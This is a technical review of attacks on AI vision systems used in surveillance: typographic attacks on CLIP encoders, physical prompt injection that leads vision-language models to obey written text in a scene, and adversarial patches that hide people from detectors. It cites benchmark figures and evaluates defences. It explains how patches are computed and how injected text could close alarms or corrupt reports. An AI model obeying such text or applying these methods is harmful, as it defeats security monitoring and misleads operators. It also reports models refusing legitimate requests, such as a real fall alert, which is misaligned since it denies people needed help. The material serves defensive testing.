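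To find the heads responsible, they put text in a known part of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the class token's attention went there in each head:

score = attention on tiles with text / attention on all tiles

A hypothetical head that puts 0.40 of its attention on the class token, 0.45 on tiles with text and 0.15 on the other tiles would score 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. In the smallest encoder, most heads showed no preference for text, but a few, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the average.

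A high score doesn't prove that a head causes the errors, so Hufe and colleagues also changed the attention directly. The attack weakened when they moved attention from the tiles to the class token and strengthened when they moved it back. Their final sets of heads made up only 4.5% to 10.1% of the heads in each encoder.

A head can also attend to lettering without passing on what it says. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, a July paper from the same group as the label-free study, therefore took the content of each tile into account:

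attribution(j) = A(j) × (V(j) − F)

Here A(j) is tile j's share of the attention, V(j) measures how strongly its content points in a chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V. Suppose a tile with text and a tile without it each get half the attention, with V at 0.8 and 0.2. F is then 0.5, so the text tile's attribution is +0.15 and the other's is −0.15. If V were 0.5 for both, both attributions would be zero, however much attention the text received. The July method tries many random directions and selects the heads whose positive attributions fall mainly on text. The search took less than a minute for each of five encoders.

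The label-free study, from November, found that these heads respond more to the look of writing than to its meaning. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled characters, the ranking of heads stayed almost the same in a small encoder (rank correlation 0.98) and similar in a larger one (0.79). Blank borders also produced a fairly similar ranking in the small encoder, so some of its "reading" heads probably respond to edges as well.

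### A forced choice and a ranked search

The damage the lettering does depends on how the system uses the similarity scores. Suppose an encoder has to label a crop of a suitcase as either "suitcase" or "guitar". In this invented example, the similarities are 0.26 and 0.18. CLIP's usual scale of 100 turns these into 26 and 18, so the probability of "suitcase" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or over 99.9%.

The owner then puts a guitar shop's sticker on the suitcase. The similarity to "suitcase" falls by only 0.04, to 0.22, and the similarity to "guitar" rises to 0.27. The probability of "suitcase" is now 1/(1 + e⁵), or under 1%, so the model labels the suitcase a guitar.

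A search for "suitcase" ranks crops by their score for that word alone, so the sticker only moves the suitcase down the ranking. Suppose the sticker lowers the suitcase's score from 0.26 to 0.22. If 40 other crops in the archive score above 0.26 and 700 score above 0.22, the suitcase drops from 41st place to 701st, and an investigator who checks the first 100 thumbnails will miss it. Narrowing the search to one camera and one hour might leave only five higher-scoring crops, which would put the suitcase sixth.

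If a system uses a score threshold, the same small drop could remove the suitcase from the results or prevent a live alert. An open-vocabulary detector that assigns the best label from a user's list is closer to the forced choice. The sticker also causes the opposite error by raising the suitcase's rank in searches for "guitar".

### What the SCAM photographs show

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 encoders on 1,162 photographs, which nine people took indoors and outdoors with different phones. Each photograph shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words, far more variety than earlier collections of this kind.

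Every photograph also has two edited versions. In the clean version, the researchers covered the writing with the note's own colour, leaving a blank note, so any difference in accuracy between the original and clean versions comes from the writing, not the note itself. In the synthetic version, they put the same word back digitally in a standard font.

The encoder had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwriting and 36 with digital lettering, but the encoders differed enormously. These five all did almost perfectly on the clean photographs:

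| Encoder and training data | Clean | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x64, OpenAI | 99% | 32% | 32% |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 99% | 40% | 27% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 99% | 69% | 52% |
| ViT-B-16-SigLIP, WebLI | 99% | 81% | 75% |
| ViT-B-16, CommonPool filtered by text | 98% | 92% | 85% |

With two options, an accuracy below 50% means that the encoder chose the written word more often than the object. Eight of the nine encoders that OpenAI trained did so on the handwritten notes. A buyer who wants to know how a product handles lettering therefore needs more detail than "built on CLIP". How common the weakness is across vendors depends partly on which encoders they build on.

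The average also includes 13 encoders with so little training that they got only 73% to 91% of the clean photographs right. The handwriting hardly affected them, presumably because they had barely learned to recognize written words. Without those 13, the average loss is about 30 points, which is a better guide to encoders that somebody might use.

Training data made a large difference. Seven of the encoders share the ViT-B-16 design and were each trained on about a billion samples, but their makers filtered the web data differently. Their accuracy with handwriting ranged from 71% to 92%. The lowest-scoring encoder was trained on images and captions that an OpenAI CLIP model had rated as good matches. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filter passes on the older model's weakness, which is plausible because a model that can read text in images will give high ratings to pictures that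 contain the words of their captions.

Encoders that cut the image into smaller tiles were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because small tiles preserve the shapes of letters better. The number of parameters was not clearly related to the losses.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital lettering is a good substitute for handwriting, though for encoders it somewhat overstates their vulnerability. Among encoders with more than 90% clean accuracy, handwriting fooled the average encoder on about 359 photographs and digital lettering on about 495, with 341 in common. Digital lettering therefore worked on nearly all the photographs where handwriting did, but also on many where it didn't.

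These losses were measured by making each encoder choose between two labels, so they are unsuitable for predicting how many people or vehicles a search would miss. They are better for comparing encoders, because all of them were tested this way.

### Large generative models lose less

Westerhoff and colleagues asked a dozen generative models to make the same choice in a written question with two possible answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 96.8%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell by about 8 points, and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini fell by almost 15. Some open models did much worse, with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scoring 58% and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scoring 52%.

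A vision-language model can perform well even with a weak encoder. The LLaVA models all use the same OpenAI encoder, which scored 34% by itself, but the largest, with 34 billion parameters, reached 85%. The encoder must therefore have passed on enough information about the object, and the larger language model made better use of it. Larger models don't always score higher, though, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 71%.

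Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question did little to protect the models. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better in the tests brought no clear gain in robustness and lowered the model's overall performance.

The newest models in SCAM date from 2025, so a buyer can't assume that the same order holds for models released in 2026. The question was also easier than the usual surveillance task. A model that picks "clock" over "taxi" when given both words might still mention a taxi when asked to describe the image in its own words.

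### Uniforms, vans and slogans

The clock labeled "taxi" is an easy case because anyone can see that the label is wrong. Much of the lettering that cameras record is harder to judge.

A search for "security guard" may well return an intruder wearing a jacket marked with that job title, but a human looking at the crop would probably make the same mistake, because nothing in the picture contradicts the jacket. This is impersonation, which a better encoder can't prevent, though a check of staff badges might. The term "typographic attack" makes sense only where the picture contains evidence that a sensible viewer would trust over the words.

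Lettering can harm a search even when it is accurate. A bakery's name on the side of a white van helps someone searching for "bakery van", and Axis encourages searches for text, logos and brand names. But the name may also shift the van's embedding towards bread and cakes, so that the van ranks lower in a search for "white van".

Slogans can also cause false matches. Someone in a T-shirt that reads "I'd rather be fishing" may turn up in a search for "person fishing". Any viewer would spot the mistake at once, so by the test above it has the same structure as an attack, although the wearer didn't intend one. Before testing deliberate attacks, a site would benefit from counting the errors that ordinary clothes, vans and posters already cause.

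These cases show that a simple rule such as "ignore all text" would not work. Whether the encoder should use the lettering depends on the query, but each crop has only one stored embedding, which must work for both "white van" and "van with text Axis". A generative model has an advantage because it receives the question together with the image.

### From close-ups to surveillance crops

SCAM's photographs show objects at close range with legible writing. A doorbell or reception-desk camera may come close to those conditions, but a camera high above a car park doesn't.

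A crop fits tightly around the van or person, so lettering takes up about the same share of the crop at any distance. This matters because Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the note filled more of the picture. But the farther away the van or person is, the fewer pixels the crop contains. If a van is 60 pixels high and its lettering is a tenth of that height, each letter is six pixels high. Enlarging the crop for the encoder adds no detail. Motion blur, compression and folds in clothing make letters even harder to read.

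The choice of crop may partly offset this, because a system that saves the sharpest view of each object will often save the one in which its lettering is easiest to read. Tuning a model on surveillance footage, as Axis does, could make it more or less sensitive to text, depending on what the footage contains.

Some evidence on crops comes from a robotics study in which Iranmanesh and Liu simulated a household robot that had to fetch a named object. A detector drew boxes around objects, and CLIP compared each crop with the object's name, much as a surveillance search compares crops with a query. Without an attack, the right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. The researchers set the threshold at 0.28. A printed label with the object's name could score in the same range as the object, so no threshold would reliably have separated the two.

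With such a label in the scene, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials. In 37 of these it took the label itself, and in the other three it took an object in front of the label, because the text was visible in the background of that object's crop. A surveillance model could similarly misidentify a person walking past a shop sign, even if nothing is written on their clothes.

However, Iranmanesh and Liu tested the attack under favourable conditions. They placed the labels where the robot was likely to see them, and chose the 59 trials from 1,199 because the robot could do most or all of the task without an attack. They had also added CLIP to a robot that normally used another detector, which they considered immune to lettering. The study supports the idea that text in a crop can push a score over a threshold, but it doesn't report how often this happens with blurred crops from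 real cameras.

A site can measure that rate with a paired test like SCAM's, comparing results with the lettering visible and covered at several distances. If the difference disappears beyond a certain distance, the problem affects only cameras closer to the lettering than that.

### Defences that suppress reading

The most direct defence is to remove the words from the picture. Hufe and colleagues used text-detection software to find lettering and blurred it before encoding the image. This raised one encoder's accuracy on photographs with overlaid words from 47% to 80%, and changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by no more than 0.3 points. However, the overlaid words were in common computer fonts, which text-detection software should find fairly easily. A surveillance system would also have to run the software on every crop.

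Their own method, Dyslexify, instead switches off reading heads inside the encoder. It tries the heads in order of their text score and keeps each one off if that improves accuracy on images with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images has dropped by one point, or when too many heads in a row have failed to help. The encoder needs no retraining, and later images need no extra processing. Blurring did better than Dyslexify on the overlaid words in all five encoders, but it adds processing for each image.

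Defense-Prefix, an older method, adds learned text before each class name and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The November study by Liu and colleagues compared it with Dyslexify and their own methods. The table gives the average accuracy of five encoders. Results for the July method come from the group's earlier paper. RTA-100 contains 1,000 images with misleading words, and the last column covers photographs into which an image editor had inserted signs, watermarks and similar lettering.

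| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Inserted lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| July method | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| November method, heads always off | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| November method, heads off when unusually active | 81.2% | 69.4% | 76.2% |

All the defences help a good deal, but none solves the problem. Liu and colleagues found that, with the July method, the encoders still labelled 13% to 23% of the RTA-100 images with the written word, compared with 31% to 46% without it.

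The last row of the table describes a more selective version. The researchers first record how strongly each reading head normally contributes on images without text. At test time, they switch a head off only if

(φ − μ)/σ > θ

where φ is its contribution on the current image, μ and σ are the usual mean and standard deviation, and θ is a set threshold. If a head normally contributes 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a contribution of 3.2 is three standard deviations above normal. The selective version mainly protects ordinary images. With one way of choosing the heads, it reduced the largest encoder's loss on ordinary photographs from about 3 points to 0.4.

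Dyslexify impairs reading more than the small losses on ordinary photographs suggest, because naming an object rarely requires reading. Hufe and colleagues measured this separately by testing how well the encoders matched pictures of words to the right word. Dyslexify lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 percentage points. On the easier version of the test, the smallest encoder fell from about 56% to 25%. They advise against using the modified encoders where reading text is useful. This includes any product that lets users search for the name on a van.

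The selective method may not avoid this drawback. It leaves alone images that barely activate the reading heads, but a legitimate company name can activate them just as a misleading note does. Liu and colleagues did not measure how the method affects the reading of legitimate text, or test it against attackers who adapt their lettering to the defence.

Silencing the selected heads helps generative models much less. These models usually take in the embeddings of all the tiles, so protecting the class token isn't enough, and the researchers had to silence the heads for every tile. In the July tests, this raised average accuracy on questions about images with misleading text by 1.0 to 1.7 points in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and by almost nothing in InternVL3.5. In the November paper, switching off random heads in the same layers worked about as well as switching off the selected ones on the easy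 and medium questions, so even the small gains in that paper may have little to do with how the models read text.

For archive search, a vendor could store two embeddings of each crop, one from the normal encoder and one with reading suppressed. Queries about lettering would use the first, and queries about appearance would use the second. This would add storage and processing. The published gains are for classification, so the vendor would still have to show that the second embedding improves search rankings. Defense-Prefix might take less work to try because it changes only the text side and leaves the stored image embeddings as they are. A buyer should test any of these defences by running a query such as "van with text Axis" with the defence on and off, on footage where the right answers are known.

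## Written instructions that a describing model obeys

In physical prompt injection, someone places text in a camera's view, and a generative vision-language model follows it as an instruction. The injected command can make the model abandon the operator's question, for example by giving a fixed reply or refusing to describe the scene, whereas a typographic attack supplies a false label that leads the model to answer the question wrongly.

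Written text can also change a model's decision without giving an order. *CHAI* (2025) describes attacks that use misleading signs against drones and other robotic vehicles. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) repeats one of them, in which a false assurance on a crowded rooftop led a drone's model to choose that roof as a landing site.

### Why the model has no firm boundary

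Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a visitor types a name into a web form, a well-designed program passes it to the database in a field that the database never executes. A generative model has no such field. It receives the embeddings of the image tiles and the operator's words in one sequence, and its attention heads mix the two. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, a paper on defences, write a head's output at position i as a sum:

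z(i) = Σ a(i,m) v(m) over image tiles + Σ a(i,m) v(m) over all other positions

Here v(m) is the content at position m, and a(i,m) is the weight it gets. If an attention head gives a weight of 0.4 to tiles with lettering and 0.1 to the operator's request, the lettering will usually contribute more to the result. The model has clues about which parts came from the image, and training can teach it to favor the operator's request, but nothing in the calculation enforces this.

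Chang and colleagues call the resulting problem trust boundary confusion. An image doesn't record who wrote the words in it, so the model receives a site's own warning sign and an intruder's sheet of paper in the same form.

The attack works only if the model both reads the text and follows it. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, gave several models a picture of a tiger with an instruction written across it. All of them could read the words, but the models with 3 to 32 billion parameters didn't obey. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4 followed a simple instruction, but only GPT-4 followed a harder one. The results show that reading and obeying are separate abilities, but this preliminary test used only one animal, so it doesn't show how often models do either.

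More capable models don't always obey, though. Chang and colleagues tested seven models that planned actions for a user. Most could read overlaid text well, but in one comparison without any defence, misleading text diverted the models in only 0% to 11.5% of cases. GPT-5 was among those that never followed it.

### What smart glasses recorded

*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), a study of smart glasses, reports much higher rates for some models. It tested 12 models on six kinds of manipulation. The injected text was meant to make a model refuse to analyse the scene, give wrong directions, call a dangerous path safe, use an offensive word, or describe a person or an event negatively. The attacker knew the type of scene but not the wearer's question.

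The researchers added text digitally to 600 images. They then printed it, placed it in real indoor settings and photographed it with Meta's smart glasses. They report more than 200 real environments in the abstract, but more than 200 photographs in their description of the data. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer met the attacker's goal. When the goal was wrong directions, an answer didn't count as a success if the model openly attributed it to the sign.

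Li and colleagues report success rates of up to 96% in simulation and up to 60% in real settings. The 60% must be some kind of average, because several individual results are higher. The largest Qwen3-VL model followed the text in every photograph for three of the six goals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in at most 23% of photographs for any goal. Most of these percentages are multiples of 1/26, so each is probably based on only 26 photographs.

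Distance had the largest effect, as these results for six of the models show:

| Model | 1 m | 2.5 m | Bright | Dim | Front | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67% | 29% | 55% | 48% | 61% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 29% | 48% | 39% | 44% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 30% | 36% | 34% | 37% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 0% | 18% | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24% | 19% | 20% | 23% | 21% | 20% |
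| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 0% | 9% | 5% | 9% | 7% |

Dim light and a 45-degree view usually lowered the attack's success rate by a few points. Increasing the distance from 1 to 2.5 metres cut it by more than half for the most vulnerable model and to zero for two others.

### What a vehicle's camera recorded

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests on a small unmanned vehicle in an office, on one floor of a building and outdoors at road level. A generative model chose the vehicle's next move from its camera's images. Printed instructions succeeded in 80% to 98% of the main tests, depending on which of six models controlled the vehicle. In simulated indoor and outdoor scenes with ten models, most success rates were above 70%, though those against Claude 3.5 Haiku were between 16% and 35%.

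These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the glasses. Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained the attacker's target word, so a model that merely mentioned the sign could count as fooled. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

The attack weakened sharply as the text became harder to read. Its success rate fell from 81–99% at one metre to 5–36% at five metres, and strong motion blur reduced it to 25–55%. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the attack worked only 3–31% of the time, although Ling and colleagues call it highly robust to viewing angle. Darkness weakened it much less, with success rates of 55–97% at night.

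Newer commercial models aren't necessarily safe either. *Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026) found existing visual injections much less effective against models available only through an API, but its own method made the frontier models it tested produce exact, harmful outputs.

### A fixed camera and a standing question

Neither the glasses nor the vehicle was a surveillance camera, and there seems to be no published test of written instructions on real surveillance footage. Several studies come close. *FrameShield* (2025) forced false captions from models that detect anomalies in video, but it used adversarial perturbations instead of readable text. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) added text to videos that made models misdescribe the action, but the text was a false label rather than a command. Cavasin and colleagues asked standing yes-or-no questions about real surveillance footage but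 did not report an injection test.

In the nearest test, *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 19 scenarios staged in a home with equipment that included cameras. Three scenarios contained speech or on-screen text that a model might mistake for a command. With the plainest prompt, Qwen3-VL-30B carried out none of the 14 actions it should have refused, including the three in those scenarios. But it also refused all three actions it should have carried out, one of which was an alert for a real fall. Refusing everything would have scored 82% for accuracy, so a test of resistance to injection is of little use unless it also checks that real alarms get through.

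The attack is harder against a fixed, distant camera because the letters may be too small to read, as with misleading labels. But a zoom lens can restore the detail, and a visitor can walk right up to a doorbell camera. A site should therefore check which of its cameras capture ordinary signs clearly enough to read, instead of relying on distance.

A standing question helps the attacker in another way. People who wear smart glasses ask different things, but a system that asks the same question about every frame gives the same text repeated chances to work. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a sign has a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm in each frame, and the system checks one frame a second. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a minute would be

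1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

Suppressing an alarm is harder because the text has to work on every frame that shows the event. If each frame is independent, the text works on 90% of them, and a break-in appears in ten frames, the chance of suppressing all ten alerts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Neighbouring frames from a fixed camera look almost the same, however, so the text will tend to work on most of them or on hardly any.

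Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" limits what an injection can put into the record, but it can also hide a failure. Cavasin and colleagues treat a reply that the software can't parse as uncertain, so it raises no alert. An injection could therefore suppress an alert just by making the model reply with something irrelevant. Logging such replies as faults and sending the frames to a person would be safer.

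### From a false sentence to a wrong action

If a model writes event summaries, an injected instruction can put a false account into the incident report and the search index. An investigator who searches those descriptions may never open the right clip. The injected text may also reach a second model. Chang and colleagues found that some injected text remained a threat after one model transcribed it, because the next model received the transcription as ordinary words. A surveillance system that summarises a whole shift from stored descriptions could have the same problem, even if the summarising model receives no images.

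The harm is more immediate when a model checks alarms. The first-stage detector may have found the intruder, but if the model follows instructions on a sign in the same frame and calls the alarm false, the system may close the alarm before anyone looks. A person can correct the mistake only if the system keeps the alarm.

An agent can turn the same mistake into an action, such as unlocking a door or calling someone. In one of Chang and colleagues' demonstrations, a phrase in a nearby artwork made a robot arm refuse a legitimate request. The same model went ahead with moving a toy despite a handwritten warning about wet paint. The artwork represented ordinary background text, so the test should also include posters and notices around a site.

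A CLIP-style encoder that only ranks images can't follow written instructions, although a written command may change a crop's rank, as other misleading words do. If a product uses an encoder to find clips and a generative model to describe them, both steps are open to typographic attacks, and the description step is also open to physical prompt injection.

### Masking the text

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore text in the image. Ling and colleagues compared this with masking the text before the model receives the image, and tried a strict and a loose version of each. The strict versions applied to all text, while the loose ones applied only to text that seemed irrelevant or harmful, or that contained listed keywords. All four reduced the attack's success. Masking all text worked best, but it also removed signs the system might need to read. The keyword filter preserved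 more useful text but missed instructions that contained none of the keywords.

Li and colleagues tried a more selective filter. Text-recognition software finds the words in an image, a language model scores how likely each piece of text is to be a malicious instruction, and the filter blurs the pieces that score high. For the three goals on which the largest Qwen model had always followed the text, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 12% and 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's worst result fell from 100% to 4%. The filter did little in a few cases, such as negative event descriptions by the smallest Qwen model, where the success rate fell only from 19% to 15%.

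The filter adds text recognition and, whenever it finds words, another model call before the main model can answer. With a fixed camera, the system could save some of that work by reusing scores for signs that haven't changed. The filter can also blur useful text. Li and colleagues argue that selective masking limits this loss, but they give no measured rate. The scoring model also has to read the attacker's words, so a tester should check whether text can influence its score.

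### Detecting the effect inside the encoder

Li and colleagues' second defence compares the image encoder's embeddings of the original image with those of the filtered version. If the embedding of a tile differs unusually strongly between the two, the defence moves it part of the way towards the filtered one. In symbols,

e(new) = e + α(e(filtered) − e)

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.8, the embedding moves four fifths of the way. Unlike blurring, this can leave some of the original information in place.

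The tests covered only two models and one task, misleading directions. The attack's success rate fell from 35% to 8% on Llama 3.2 and from 4% to zero on the smallest Qwen model. The masking filter alone gave the same figures, so there's no evidence yet that the extra step improves protection. The extra step also depends on the filter to produce the comparison image and requires access to the encoder, which a vendor using a model through an API usually doesn't have.

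Nguyen and colleagues look for signs that an answer comes from an attack. One of their two checks asks whether the answer would remain likely if the operator had asked something unrelated:

score = average of [log p(answer | unrelated question) − log p(answer | real question)]

If "a man is loading a van" has a probability of 0.5 after the real question and 0.001 after a question about arithmetic, the difference in natural logarithms is about −6.2. For an injected reply with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the difference is only about −0.1, which suggests that the reply hardly depends on the question. The other check removes unusual activity in the model's image processing and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. If either check flags an answer, the system generates a new one without that activity.

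This reduced average attack success from 86–90% to at most 0.6% on four models, but the attacks were adversarial perturbations and the attackers didn't know about the defence. Readable instructions may be harder to catch because normal images often contain lettering. On development data, the checks also flagged 5.2% of clean answers. At one question a second, a single camera would produce about 4,500 such flags a day, each requiring another answer.

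### Text as evidence, never as an instruction

Chang and colleagues divide the work among three model calls instead of one. The first lists the text and symbols in the image, the second judges whether they are legitimate, and the third plans the action. With this method, misleading text succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases across seven models. Six of the models still followed at least 90% of the helpful signs, but DeepSeek-VL followed only 38%. In a GPT-4o test, a filter that removed every embedded instruction blocked all the misleading ones but also all the helpful ones.

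A surveillance system can avoid much of this dilemma. A robot may need to stop at a "road closed" sign, but a model that describes footage only needs to report that the sign is there. Nguyen and colleagues state the principle in their threat model: image content is evidence for answering the question and should not replace trusted instructions. For surveillance, the design rule can be stricter: *the system never treats text read from a scene as an instruction.*

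The model might not follow that sentence in the prompt, so the software should also store visible text in a separate field, label it as a quotation and keep it out of the instructions for any later model. Permission to close an alarm or open a door should come from the operator's settings, whatever the description contains.

A buyer can test the rule by filming the same event with a blank sheet in view, then with a harmless sentence on the sheet, then with an instruction on it. If only the instruction changes the model's answer, the model is probably obeying it. If the harmless sentence also changes the answer, the model has a more general problem with visible text, which a filter for commands won't fix.

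## Adversarial patches that hide or misplace a person

An adversarial patch is a computed pattern that a person wears or carries. It can make a detector draw no box around the person, or draw the box in the wrong place. If the patch makes the first-stage detector miss the person, no crop of them reaches the search model, regardless of that model's language ability.

A patch covers part of the body, as an umbrella or a blank sheet would, but its pattern also disrupts the features the model uses to recognise a person.

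Unlike readable text, which works through its meaning, an adversarial patch usually means nothing to a human and has to be computed against a particular model. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, though. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) found that the patterns they computed against generative models contained shapes resembling text, while those computed against detectors consisted of fine, busy detail.

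*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presented the first patch against a person detector. With the patch, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found without one, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise. *PBCAT* (2025) recounts how later researchers turned the idea into repeating fabric textures that work from several angles and patterns that look like camouflage.

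An attacker with a copy of the model computes a patch by starting from an arbitrary pattern. Software calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output, makes the changes that weaken the detection, and repeats this over photographs of many different people. The finished pattern can then work on people who were not in the photographs.

### What the pattern lowers

A fixed-class detector gives each candidate box a score for "person" and reports the boxes that score above a threshold. It usually produces several overlapping candidates for the same person, so a patch must lower all their scores below the threshold to hide that person. Suppose three candidates score 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62, and the threshold is 0.5. If a patch lowers the first two to 0.40 but leaves the third at 0.62, the detector still reports the person.

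In an open-vocabulary detector, an adversarial patch lowers the match between a region of the image and the word "person" by moving the region's embedding away from the word's. The operator's text and its embedding don't change.

A generative model writes bounding boxes as part of its answer. An adversarial patch lowers the probability that the model begins a box for the person it is meant to hide. Suppose that without the patch, the model has a 0.95 probability of beginning the box and a 0.03 probability of ending its answer instead. If the patch changes these to 0.30 and 0.60, software that always picks the most likely continuation will return no box.

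A person score, a text match and a probability are on different scales, so a drop of 0.3 in one can't be compared with a drop of 0.3 in another. Liang and colleagues therefore compared all three kinds of model by whether any reported box fits the person.

### The grey patch and the success rate

A model counted as having found the person if at least one of its boxes had an intersection over union of 0.5 or more with the correct box. Intersection over union is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

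Liang and colleagues then ran every test twice, once with the computed pattern and once with a plain grey patch in its place. They counted the pattern's effect only on images where the model still found the person behind the grey patch, and called the result the conditional attack success rate:

cASR = (1/|G|) Σ f(i), summed over the images i in G

G is the set of images in which the model finds the person despite the grey patch, and |G| is the number of images in G. For each image i in G, f(i) is 1 if the model no longer finds the person when the pattern replaces the grey, and 0 otherwise.

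In a hypothetical test of 100 photographs, the model finds the person in 80 when the grey patch is used. With the pattern, it misses 24 of those 80, so the conditional attack success rate is 24/80, or 30%. Of the 20 people it missed with the grey patch, it misses 18 again and finds 2. Counting every failure with the pattern would therefore give 42 out of 100. Subtracting the grey patch's 20 failures would give 22%, which is too low, partly because it divides by all 100 photographs when the pattern could cause new failures in only 80.

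The grey-patch control matters most for detectors that draw tight boxes. Such a detector may shrink its box when something covers the middle of the body, and so fail an overlap test that a less precise detector passes. Without the control, it would score worse because of its precision.

Each failure is then one of three kinds. In an omission, the model returns no valid box. In a substitution, it draws a box that closely fits the patch. In a displacement, it draws a box that fits neither the person nor the patch. If the 24 failures in the example consist of 16 omissions, 2 substitutions and 6 displacements, the 30% failure rate splits into 20%, 2.5% and 7.5%.

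### Eleven models under attack

Liang and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each of eleven models and tested it on 331 photographs not used to compute it, each showing exactly one person. The models are three fixed-class detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors and five generative models small enough to run on a device near the camera.

| Model | Kind | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
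|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed-class | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO26s | Fixed-class | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed-class | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Open-vocabulary | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Grounding DINO Base | Open-vocabulary | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
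| InternVL3-2B | Generative | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Generative | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Generative | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Generative | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Generative | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

The fixed-class detectors lost between 61.9% and 78.3% of the people they could find behind a grey patch. The generative models lost between 9.2% and 57.7%, and the worst two did slightly worse than Grounding DINO Base and far worse than YOLO-World. Replacing a detector with a generative model could therefore make a system much safer or no safer, depending on which two models are swapped.

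These figures measure a worst case. Liang and colleagues had full access to every model they attacked, and they pasted the patterns into image files without printing any. The word "physical" in their title refers to the threat they have in mind. The generative models have between 1.3 and 3.1 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that some vendors reach through an API. The researchers also didn't test one model's pattern on another, so the table doesn't show whether a single patch would work against several products.

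One result suggests that such patterns can be specific to particular models. In 41 of the photographs, the person wears a shirt with a pattern other researchers had computed against older detectors. Before Liang and colleagues added their own patches, every model found at least 95% of these people. With the new patches, both YOLO detectors and InternVL3 missed everyone they had found behind the grey patch, while YOLO-World missed 2.5%, a single person.

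The ranking also depends on the confidence threshold, the minimum score at which a detector reports a box. The table uses 0.5 for fixed-class detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduces Grounding DINO Tiny's failure rate from 63.6% to 4.5%, but YOLO-World's only from 18.2% to 11.1%, which reverses their order. Raising it to 0.4 increases Grounding DINO Tiny's failure rate to 81.2%. In most cases, the pattern had evidently lowered the person's score below the threshold rather than removed the person from Grounding DINO's output.

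However, lowering the threshold also produces more false detections of bins, shadows and coats on hooks, which the comparison doesn't count. A fair comparison of two detectors would set both to the same number of false alarms on the site's own footage, then count how many patch wearers each one misses. The fixed-class detectors gained less from a lower threshold. At 0.1, YOLO11s still lost 67.2% of the people and RT-DETRv2 lost 34.7%.

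### Why the output format matters

Two of the five generative models, InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2, must produce a special marker before they can give a box. If the pattern makes that marker unlikely enough, the model never starts the box. At least 96% of these two models' failures were omissions, about the same as for the YOLO11s and YOLO26s detectors, which similarly discard any box whose confidence falls below a threshold.

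Qwen3-VL, LFM2.5-VL and MiniCPM-V write the coordinates as ordinary text, so no single marker determines whether a box exists. The models tend to fill in the requested numbers even when they cannot make out the person. The pattern can still make those numbers wrong, but a slightly wrong box passes the overlap test. This helps explain why these three models had the lowest failure rates of the five and almost no omissions.

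The result may also mean that the test was easier for the models without a gate. Liang and colleagues designed every pattern to suppress the box, which is an ideal target in a model with a gate but a poor one in a model without. An attack designed to move the coordinates might do more damage to models without a gate, and the researchers call for tests with other objectives. The link between format and failure is also an association based on only two models in one group and three in the other, so results from a few more models could weaken it.

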